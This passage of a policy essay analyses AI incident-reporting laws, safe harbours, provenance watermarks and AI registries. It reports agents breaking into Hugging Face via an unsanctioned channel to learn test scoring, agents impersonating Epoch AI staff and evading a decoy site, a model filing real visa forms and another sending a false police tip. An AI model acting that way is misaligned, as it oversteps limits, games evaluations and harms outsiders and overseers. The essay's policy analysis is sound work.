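| California | Since January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours for the same risk |
| European Union | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, under a voluntary code |

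Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. In New York, reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In California, they go to the state's emergency services office.

The states' reporting deadlines differ more than their thresholds. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), all three states use essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists harmful tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths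 or $1 billion in damage. The definition of an incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but in California the deception must point to a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. If the state discovered one in four concealed incidents, hiding one would cost a developer at most $250,000 on average, which matters little to a company like OpenAI. The law may still lead companies to report because of their lawyers' advice and concern for their reputation, since few want a court to find that they hid a fatal accident. It does nothing about incidents below the threshold.

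### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran on its agents in July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

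Other developers running similar tests had an obvious interest in those details. But California said the attack did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured. Fischer and Presta found that no such breakout had clearly met the definition in any of the three state laws. A threshold that excludes 700 agents attacking another company is too high for a law meant to collect early evidence.

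OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI also published a technical report and gave METR access for its investigation.

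The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta reported. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Both governments were responding to the attack itself, and OpenAI might have faced the same investigation and lawsuit if someone else had revealed it. Even so, another developer could reasonably see OpenAI's experience as a warning against reporting.

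In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had opposed the law before the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The change of mind may have been sincere, but it also fits the table above, where a developer gets −3 if it reports alone and 2 if a law makes its rival report as well.

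### Incidents that nobody has noticed

Anthropic disclosed more incidents in October 2026. In one, it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

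In another case, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about a delay of roughly two months. Hoefer uses the case to distinguish when an incident happens from when a company detects it and when it reports it.

Reporting deadlines do little about slow detection. New York's 72-hour deadline will run from when a developer determines that a critical incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If such a rule had applied to the false tip, the 72 hours would have started in late September, and the police would have heard at most a few days earlier.

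The reasonable-belief test is still useful because it stops a developer from delaying a report until it has finished its own investigation. OpenAI did that after one of its agents broke into a website for Australian Medicare statistics. It waited a month before telling the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

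If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer detects it, developers have a reason to monitor less. Good monitoring costs money and gives them more incidents to report, and they can't miss a deadline for an incident they never detect. A reporting law therefore also needs rules on what to monitor and which records to keep. Without those rules, developers that monitor well will appear to have worse safety records than those that don't.

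Anthropic's disclosures also show that the table understates the payoff from reporting for some companies. The visa applications had caused little harm, and Anthropic reported them to the government itself. A company that sells its products partly on their safety may gain enough trust from reporting to outweigh the embarrassment. But those gains depend on customers and officials treating a company that reports better than one that stays silent. In this case, the White House's task force on advanced AI responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and the police criticised the delay.

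### Protection for those who report

Governments could make reporting less risky by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to use a report against the developer that files it. If a developer loses 3 units by reporting, and 2 of them come from legal risk, the promise reduces the loss to 1. A purely selfish developer would still stay silent, because reporting would leave it worse off.

Aviation solved this problem by giving reporters something of value. After the crash in Virginia, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect confidential reports, but pilots were wary of confiding in an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details before publishing anything. A pilot who files within ten days of an accidental violation can also avoid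 the penalty if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This waiver excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations, as well as pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. A great many people will therefore report their own mistakes under the right conditions, though these totals don't measure how many incidents pilots leave out.

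The waiver works because pilots worry that somebody else will report them. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, and the penalty would amount to a loss of 10. If there is an even chance that the FAA will find out, a pilot who stays silent loses 5 on average. Filing a report means losing perhaps 1 in time and trouble but removes the penalty, so the pilot files. If the chance of discovery is only 5 per cent, the average loss from silence is 0.5, and the report is not worth the trouble.

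A safe harbour is harder to design for AI developers than for pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a handful of companies could have run a test with 1,200 frontier agents, so removing the company's name would not hide much. A waiver also gives a company little reason to report if it does not expect a penalty. Fischer and Presta note that the main American law against hacking requires proof of intentional access. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into computers, although California's lawsuit may change that. If the agents have harmed somebody, granting the developer immunity could also leave the victim without compensation.

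Aviation's protections for reporting exclude accidents, which suggests a reasonable compromise for AI. Governments could offer protection for prompt reports of near misses, and perhaps of incidents that stayed within the company, while leaving developers liable for harm to outsiders. This would give up fewer claims for compensation than protecting all reports, and might still reveal the faults that lead to serious incidents.

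### Reports only for those who report

Developers could also agree to show incident reports only to others that file them. In the example of A and B, a developer that stays silent while the other reports would then get 0 instead of 5. If both report, each still gets 2, so neither gains by stopping. But a developer that reports while the other stays silent still loses 3. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer will report if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to report (the expected payoff from reporting is 5*p* − 3, where *p* is that likelihood).

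This depends on keeping the lessons inside the group. If half the value of a report leaks out through the press or through employees who change jobs, a developer that files no reports gets 2.5 but would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out.

Existing laws don't offer this kind of exchange. In California, a developer that files a report gets no special access to anyone else's. The state may share reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government and state agencies after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. From 2027, the emergency services office must also report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

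NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, distinguishes a formal report to a government from information sharing, in which several parties exchange what they know. Only information sharing could reward those who report with access to what others know. Its members would have to be willing to withhold a safety warning from a developer that had not filed a report, even though that developer's agents might then attack one of them. This threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the members themselves, as Barrett argued about trade sanctions. In aviation, NASA makes no such threat and publishes its reports for everyone, since keeping them from an uncooperative airline would endanger passengers.

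Insurance might be a better benefit to withhold. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier AI companies set up a mutual insurer, which its customers would own. The insurer would enforce standards, and members would review one another's incidents. Each member would share the cost of the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to insist on full reports, and the insurer could refuse to cover a company that hid an incident. But the largest developers may be rich enough to do without insurance, and then losing it would not worry them much.

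### When someone else might tell

A developer may report an incident because it expects the story to come out anyway. If it would lose 8 units from exposure after a cover-up and 3 from reporting, it should report whenever the chance of exposure is above 37.5 per cent. In aviation this chance is often high. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, both crews and an air traffic controller may know, and any of them can file a report.

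In a similar case in October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small AI evaluator, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch AI, a small research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. When Trajectory sent them to a copy of the site, they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

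Both organisations published accounts on the same day, though no law required it. Trajectory even described a lapse in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) attributes their openness to each being certain that the other would publish. The paper also concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Still, the explanation fits a break-in well, because an outside victim can discover the break-in and has little reason to keep it secret.

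However, victims do not always know what happened to them. The Philadelphia police received the false tip more than two months before Anthropic told them where it came from. Publicity can also come late. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

If an agent tampers only with a developer's own systems, there may be no outside victim. The public then depends on employees to speak up, and they need protection from retaliation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed whom the law protects. This reduced the chance that such incidents would be exposed, which was already lower than for any other kind.

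### GovAI's recommendations and Singapore's pilot

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Governments should extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. They should require independent investigations of the most serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, and the preservation of specified data. They should try safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Developers should have to make plans to fix failures, and somebody should check that they carry out the plans and share the lessons with the industry.

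Of these, the safe harbour does the most to reduce what people lose by reporting. Tracing agents and preserving data would make staying silent riskier, because a victim could find out who was responsible and an investigator could check the developer's account. With better tracing, the Philadelphia police might have learned in July that the tip came from an AI model. These measures would reinforce one another, as similar measures do for pilots, who have more reason to seek protection when they expect someone else to report them.

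Mandatory reporting of near misses is the hardest of the seven to enforce. If engineers quietly disconnect a practice server from the internet before anything goes wrong, an outsider may never know there was anything to report. Aviation's confidential system relies on voluntary reports of near misses and rewards people for filing them. Even if governments required AI developers to report near misses, they might still need a safe harbour to hear about most of them.

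On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would share reports of serious failures and near misses across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported that participants could begin by agreeing on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and test the process before deciding whether to expand it. Wong gave aviation as an example of how reviewing incidents and near misses can improve safety.

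Users often have better reasons to report than developers do. A hospital whose AI note-taker invents a symptom did not build the faulty model, and it benefits if a report leads the developer to fix it. If the hospital values the repair at 4 and puts the burden of reporting at 3, it will file without any reward or threat. It may still stay silent if it fears a lawsuit from the patient. Users can also see failures that developers cannot. Matias and Zhang note that the developer of a model with open weights may never learn what happens when other people run it, so they want everyone in the supply chain to be able to report.

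The pilot could not make anyone take part. It would also have to respect commercial and security secrets, which leaves participants a lot of room to withhold embarrassing details. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting where Wong made the proposal, said experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but gave no timetable and did not say whether the pilot would go ahead.

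## Do content-provenance standards hold without enforcement?

People have to know that a harmful video is fake before they can report it as one. Provenance standards can help by recording where content came from and how people have changed it. They work only if AI tools, editing programs and social platforms use compatible marks, so choosing a format is a coordination game. But people who make deceptive fakes gain by leaving the marks out, much as a jammer gains from interference.

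### A signed record and a hidden signal

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the best-known format for provenance records, which companies often call "Content Credentials". *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the format is not a government or international standard, though the group has a programme to certify products that follow it.

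1. The tool that creates an image writes a short record of how and when it did so, including whether it used AI.
2. It calculates a code from the image's data and adds the code to the record. Any change to the image would change the code.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. An editing program that supports the format adds an entry for its changes, recalculates the code and signs again.
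5. Anyone with a suitable reader can check the signatures against a list of trusted certificates and compare the code with the image.

If somebody changes the image without updating the record, the last check fails. But a valid record shows only the file's history. If someone used a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, the camera would attach a valid record.

A watermark puts the signal in the content itself. Google's SynthID, for example, embeds an invisible but detectable pattern in an image. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains a version for text, adapted from SynthID. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and picks among them at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check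 whether the word choices match the key.

In a simplified passage with 20 such choices, each between two equally good words, a human writer would match the key about ten times, and all 20 times in only about one passage in a million. If an editor reworded half the choices in the model's text, about 15 would still match. A human writer would match at least 15 by chance in about 2 per cent of passages, so this result would justify suspicion but not an accusation. Longer passages can be identified more reliably. The signal is weaker in computer code and factual statements because the model has fewer free choices.

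Any C2PA reader can read a provenance record, but anyone can also delete it. A watermark is harder to remove, but only someone with the right key can detect it, and publishing the key would help forgers erase or imitate the mark.

### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a picture of a flooded street, brightens it in an editing program and posts it on a social platform. The model's developer pays for the software that signs and watermarks the picture, though the extra cost per picture is small. The marks let the developer recognise its own output, which it could then keep out of its training data. But most of the benefit goes to people who see the picture later, and the developer may lose customers who prefer unmarked pictures.

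An editing program can preserve the provenance record or break it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that just saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many services rely on. Keeping the record may also hurt honest users. Photoshop attaches Content Credentials automatically, and photographers complained when Meta tagged pictures they had edited in Photoshop as "Made by AI". Meta changed the tag to "AI Info", according to The Verge. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such mistakes.

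A file is most likely to lose its provenance record when someone uploads it to a platform, because most platforms process uploads in a way that removes the record. Microsoft researchers called this the most persistent problem, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The platform would have to pay to preserve the record, read it and display a label, but its users would get most of the benefit.

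Watermarks survive better than signed records. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted files from ten AI tools on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again. The downloaded files had lost most of their original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors could find. Microsoft researchers proposed combining signed records with watermarks and stored fingerprints of each file, so that a platform could reattach a lost record.

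Finally, the viewer has to notice the label. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away, where few people are likely to look.

This chain takes less work to build with a common format. If ten generators each had a private format, five platforms would need 50 readers in total to recognise everything. With one format, the generators need ten writers and the platforms five readers. An eleventh generator can then reach all five platforms by building one writer, while a generator that uses its own format may produce labels that no platform can read.

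Meta's AI tool marked images with a tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of the images in early 2026, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. If Meta wanted other platforms to label its images, it had a good reason to switch to a format that more of them read.

### Who loses by leaving out the mark?

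News publishers want readers to believe their pictures, so a publisher that drops provenance records loses useful proof even if nobody punishes it. Camera makers can sell that proof as a feature. The BBC and several camera makers have adopted the C2PA provenance standard, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera now support it at capture, according to The Machine Herald's *Provenance Record* (2026).

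The value of a camera's signature depends on how many other people use one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 news pictures, 900 are genuine and 100 are fakes without a signature. If 5 per cent of the genuine pictures are signed, 955 pictures are unsigned and only about 10 per cent of those are fake, so an editor learns almost nothing from a missing signature. If 95 per cent of the genuine pictures are signed, only 145 are unsigned, and 69 per cent of those are fake. Photographers then have a strong reason to sign their work, just as developers had to publish their test scores once their rivals did. A witness whose old phone can't sign pictures would come under unfair suspicion. This incentive also can't develop while platforms strip the signatures, because every picture then arrives without one.

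AI developers have weaker reasons to comply, especially for text. Many people don't want others to know that a chatbot wrote their essay or email. Suppose two developers compete for the same users. If both mark their chatbots' text as AI-generated, each gains 1 from greater public trust. If only one does, it loses users worth 3 to the other. If neither does, each gets 0. Each developer is better off leaving its text unmarked whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A law requiring both to mark their text would give each 1 instead of 0.

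OpenAI developed a text watermark but held it back. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reports that the company gave two reasons: people could defeat the mark by altering the whole text, and it could stigmatise non-native English speakers. Both concerns are reasonable, though a company worried about losing users would have had the same incentive to wait.

Google now lets people remove the visible logo from AI images but keeps the SynthID watermark and the C2PA record, according to VC Cafe's *AI Watermarks and the Trust Layer*. Invisible marks annoy users less, so Google loses less by marking images. But once the logo is removed, viewers depend on a platform or a detector to learn what it used to show them.

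Platforms gain from reading provenance records but not necessarily from showing them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. The poster bears most of that loss, since a viewer who skips one post may watch another on the same platform. Even so, a platform loses very little right away by not showing a label.

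People who want to deceive have a reason to remove provenance marks, because a fake is more convincing without them. By contrast, a radio station that leaves its agreed frequency for an occupied one ruins its own broadcast. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that deceivers can also use a tool that never adds marks, such as an open-source model on their own computer. Some of the reviewed studies found that labels on other posts make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label. If so, deceivers gain more from leaving out the mark as more honest people comply.

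Platforms could try to deter deceivers by withholding a benefit, for instance by showing unsigned news pictures to fewer people. But in the example where only 5 per cent of genuine pictures have a record, platforms would restrict 955 pictures, of which 855 are genuine. The penalty becomes practical only after most honest photographers have adopted the standard.

### What voluntary adoption achieved

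TikTok announced in May 2024 that it was the first video platform to use Content Credentials, according to Make Influence, a marketing company. By early 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative, an allied group that Adobe leads, had more than 6,000 members. But membership is a poor measure of use because an organisation can join without marking or labelling anything.

AI developers marked content inconsistently. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google was the only one of seven leading developers that marked text in July 2025. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026; preprint 2025) found that 38 per cent of the AI image generators it examined had adequate watermarking and 18 per cent labelled deepfakes, according to The Machine Herald's fact check.

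Platforms have labelled AI content less reliably than their announcements suggested. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools. The AI Incident Database records a test by The Washington Post in which all eight platforms stripped the provenance marker from an AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

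Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their audit on 21 September, seven weeks after the EU's marking rules began to apply. They made 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them and looked for labels a day later.

| Audit | Sample | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; Pinterest did best with 55% |
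| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files on four platforms | 61% overall; Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The overall figures aren't directly comparable, because the later audit covered X and used a wider range of tools. Of the later audit's files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled all five, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. These samples are tiny, but Instagram's increase from 15 of 105 images in March is too large to attribute to chance.

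In September, TikTok failed to label either of OpenAI's files, even though both had C2PA records, which TikTok says it looks for. It did label an image from Meta's AI tool, the kind it had missed in March.

### What changed when Article 50 took effect

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Developers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial. Organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking rule, according to Cobalt, a law firm. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's global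 turnover.

Under a voluntary code on how to comply, developers add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and can also use fingerprinting or logging. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) says no other technology meets its criteria for the metadata. The EU has therefore in effect chosen the format, which should prevent another mismatch like Meta's.

Signing the code brings a benefit that the EU can withhold. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to justify their own methods individually to national authorities. Withholding the benefit creates some extra work for the authorities but loses no trade or revenue, so the threat to withhold it is believable. The benefit has value only because the law requires companies to comply.

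The European Commission (2026) recorded that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the section for developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, although the law still applies to the systems they offer in the EU. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI models a year earlier (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). It may have found marking less burdensome, especially since it already marked its images.

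The law's effect is clearest for text. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermark from Anthropic in 2025, and in August 2026 Anthropic said it was adding one to comply with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide, saying it did not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. That reason is narrower than the common explanation for why EU rules spread abroad, which is that companies prefer to sell one product everywhere. Anthropic could still narrow the watermark's scope later.

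By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many from before August. The watermark may fail in six of the older models if a customer changes certain settings. A free tool for stripping Claude's watermark appeared within 24 hours, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*.

MIDiA Research also noted that ChatGPT's text was still unmarked. About half of the consumers in its survey used ChatGPT and roughly a tenth used Claude, so most chatbot users could avoid a watermark without changing anything. In August, OpenAI's provenance page listed marks for images and audio but not text, according to Search Engine Journal. Google already marked text from its Gemini app, so Anthropic was not the first, but both companies were competing with a chatbot that did not mark its text.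 They lose less if OpenAI soon has to comply too.

The case for crediting the law is weaker for images. Google, OpenAI and others had adopted C2PA before Article 50 applied, and four of the five platforms in Indicator's audits improved between October and March. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May. Many of the tools in the September audit were probably still in their grace period, yet 15 of the 17 files carried detectable marks. But companies had known about the deadline for two years and may have been preparing for it, so voluntary adoption before August may not have been entirely independent of the law. The safest conclusion is that shared interests produced a workable format for images and some use of it, while the law made developers apply marks more widely and led at least Anthropic to start marking text.

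### Detectors, platforms and China's rule

A watermark is of little use to readers who can't check it. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, requires large providers to offer the public a detector. In August, Indicator examined 13 companies that make AI content tools and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. Among the other six, only one company's detector correctly identified every image from that company's own tool.

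Text is even harder to check. Anthropic offers a free checker for files but has limited its text detector to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed a forerunner of the method in 2022, welcomed the EU law but was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). But with wider access, a deceiver could keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flagged it.

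Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to label what other people upload, and it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, a group that may include many of those who post deepfakes. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent labels as one way to do so but doesn't require them.

The result is weakest where deception could do the most harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts on subjects such as war and floods, examined 400 by hand and identified 43 deepfakes. Platforms had labelled only 14 of them. Deepfakes across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing ones. Their test uploads came straight from the AI tools with the marks intact, so the 61 per cent label rate for those uploads is weak evidence of how often platforms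 label posts whose makers have removed the marks.

Since September 2025, China has required platforms to review and label AI content. The rule binds the party with the least to gain from displaying a label, but it doesn't make foreign platforms recognise Chinese marks. In the September audit, files from Kling AI, a Chinese video generator, carried metadata and a visible watermark, yet Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only one of the seven uploads. The researchers found no C2PA record they could verify in Kling's files, which may explain the missing labels.

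## What could an AI registry offer that makes registering worthwhile?

The radio register protects a station's claim to a frequency, where a rival's broadcasts could interfere with its own. AI models don't interfere with one another in this way. Two chatbots sold in the same city each work as well as they would alone, and an unregistered one works as well as a registered one. A developer therefore has little reason to register a model unless registration brings some other benefit.

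| What registering could bring | Example | Does someone have to turn away the unregistered? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | The EU's database of high-risk systems, China's filing of generative AI | Yes, a government |
| An identity that other systems accept | Signed requests from AI agents | Yes, but a website may gain by doing so |
| A shared reference number | The CVE list of software flaws | No |
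| Recognition of a country's oversight | A 2023 proposal to certify countries | Yes, every member country |

### Permission to sell

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services. The latest version of the registration duty, in the European Commission's *Article 49*, requires a provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

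The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Only stand-alone systems have to go into the database, so the December 2027 date is the relevant one for registration. The amendment sets no separate start date for the database, but providers have nothing to register until the delayed rules, which decide which systems are high-risk, apply.

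Filling in the registry entry takes little work. Meeting the other legal requirements for selling a high-risk system, such as risk management and record-keeping, is a heavier burden. If a provider's European sales are worth 10 and meeting these requirements costs 6, the provider will comply as long as the EU would otherwise block those sales. If nobody checked, it would sell the system unregistered and keep the whole 10.

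Registration also helps regulators check a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk. A provider can decide this if, for instance, the system only does preparatory work for a human. The provider then avoids most of the duties but still has to register. The Commission first proposed dropping this requirement, and the EU's data protection bodies objected that doing so would undermine accountability, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The final law kept the requirement but shortened the form.

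Requiring providers to register exemption claims was the right decision, because it makes false claims easier to expose. Suppose complying with the full duties costs a provider 10 and the penalty for a false exemption claim is 40. If the claim is on a register and regulators have a 30 per cent chance of exposing it, the expected penalty is 12, so the provider complies. If nobody has to record the claim and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected penalty is only 2, so cheating is cheaper.

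Providers can also put off registering by launching before the new duties start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of an AI system before the start date, it can keep selling that system without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A provider that launches in November 2027 could therefore stay unregistered for some time. Few AI products go long without changes, but this rule gives providers a reason to keep the changes small.

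China's filing system is older and stricter. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that builds an app on a model that has already been accepted needs only a simpler local registration. This gives app makers a reason to choose an accepted model, so filing brings its developer customers as well as permission to operate.

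Both systems depend on a government being willing to do without an unregistered product. The EU loses almost nothing by keeping out one of 20 similar hiring tools, but keeping out the best frontier model could hurt European companies a lot, and its developer knows this. Developers can also decide that a market isn't worth the effort of complying. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, give the example of Google and Meta, which left China rather than follow its censorship laws.

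### An identity that other systems accept

AI agents now shop, book travel and fill in forms on other people's websites. Website owners may want to know who runs an agent and whom to contact if something goes wrong. In 2025, several companies published ways to provide this information. In Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare promoted, an agent's operator publishes a public key in an online directory. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key, and the website checks the signature against the directory. Visa's protocol for purchases builds on the same method.

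Whether operators sign depends on how websites treat unsigned agents. Suppose a shop earns 2 from each honest order and loses 10 on each fraudulent one. If one in five orders from unsigned agents is fraudulent, the shop loses 0.4 per order on average (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10) and does better by blocking them. If only one in 50 orders from signed agents is fraudulent, it earns an average of 1.76 per order from them. Operators sign because they can believe the shop will block unsigned agents in its own interest.

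If the fraud rate among unsigned agents were one in ten, the shop would earn 0.8 per order from them, so it would let everyone in and an operator would gain little by signing. An identity registry is therefore most likely to succeed where anonymous agents do real damage, as in payments. A public library's website, by contrast, would have little reason to turn anyone away.

A registry could also give agents unique names, which are the closest thing in AI to radio frequencies. If two agents shared a name, messages and payments meant for one could reach the other, so both operators would want someone to keep names distinct. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) already does this for website names. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that ICANN is a private non-profit and that no treaty was needed to set it up.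 They also note that critics, especially governments that want more say, complain that it lacks legitimate oversight.

A signature identifies whoever holds the key, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. It also matters only to agents that need someone's permission to enter. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have stopped at a request for identification. A registry also would not have done much about the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Police can hardly refuse anonymous tips, because some are true, so an agent's operator would lose nothing by leaving out the signature.

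### A shared number for each flaw

Before 1999, companies that tracked security flaws in software each used their own names for them. If one scanning tool found 100 flaws in a company's network and another found 80, the company couldn't tell which flaws were on both lists, so the total could be anything from 100 to 180. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list solved this by giving every publicly known flaw one number. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects web traffic, is CVE-2014-0160. Several hundred organisations, including most large software companies, can now assign the numbers.

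If one security company invented its own names for vulnerabilities while others used the CVE list, its customers would struggle to match its warnings with everyone else's. The company would lose by leaving the list, so nobody has to punish it. Shared naming is the only benefit in the table that comes entirely from people using the list, which makes the CVE list the closest parallel to an agreed radio channel.

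Even with agreement on the numbers, though, a software company that can number flaws in its own products may be slow to number an embarrassing one, just as a developer may be slow to file an incident report. The list also depends on money from the US government, which funds MITRE, the American non-profit that runs it. In April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. Each user could hope that somebody else would pay, even though a lapse would have hurt users all over the world.

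The AI field could use a list like this, though AI flaws are harder to catalogue. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and a company can say which versions contain them. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in three, on models from several developers, and stop working if someone rewords it, so two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether they had found the same flaw.

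Numbering the models would be easier. Test results, incident reports and provenance records all have to identify the model they concern, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A registry that only gave each version a permanent number would let people connect a bad test result with a later accident. Testers would benefit immediately from using the numbers. Developers would have to do very little, although some might not want people to be able to connect test results with accidents.

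### Certifying whole countries

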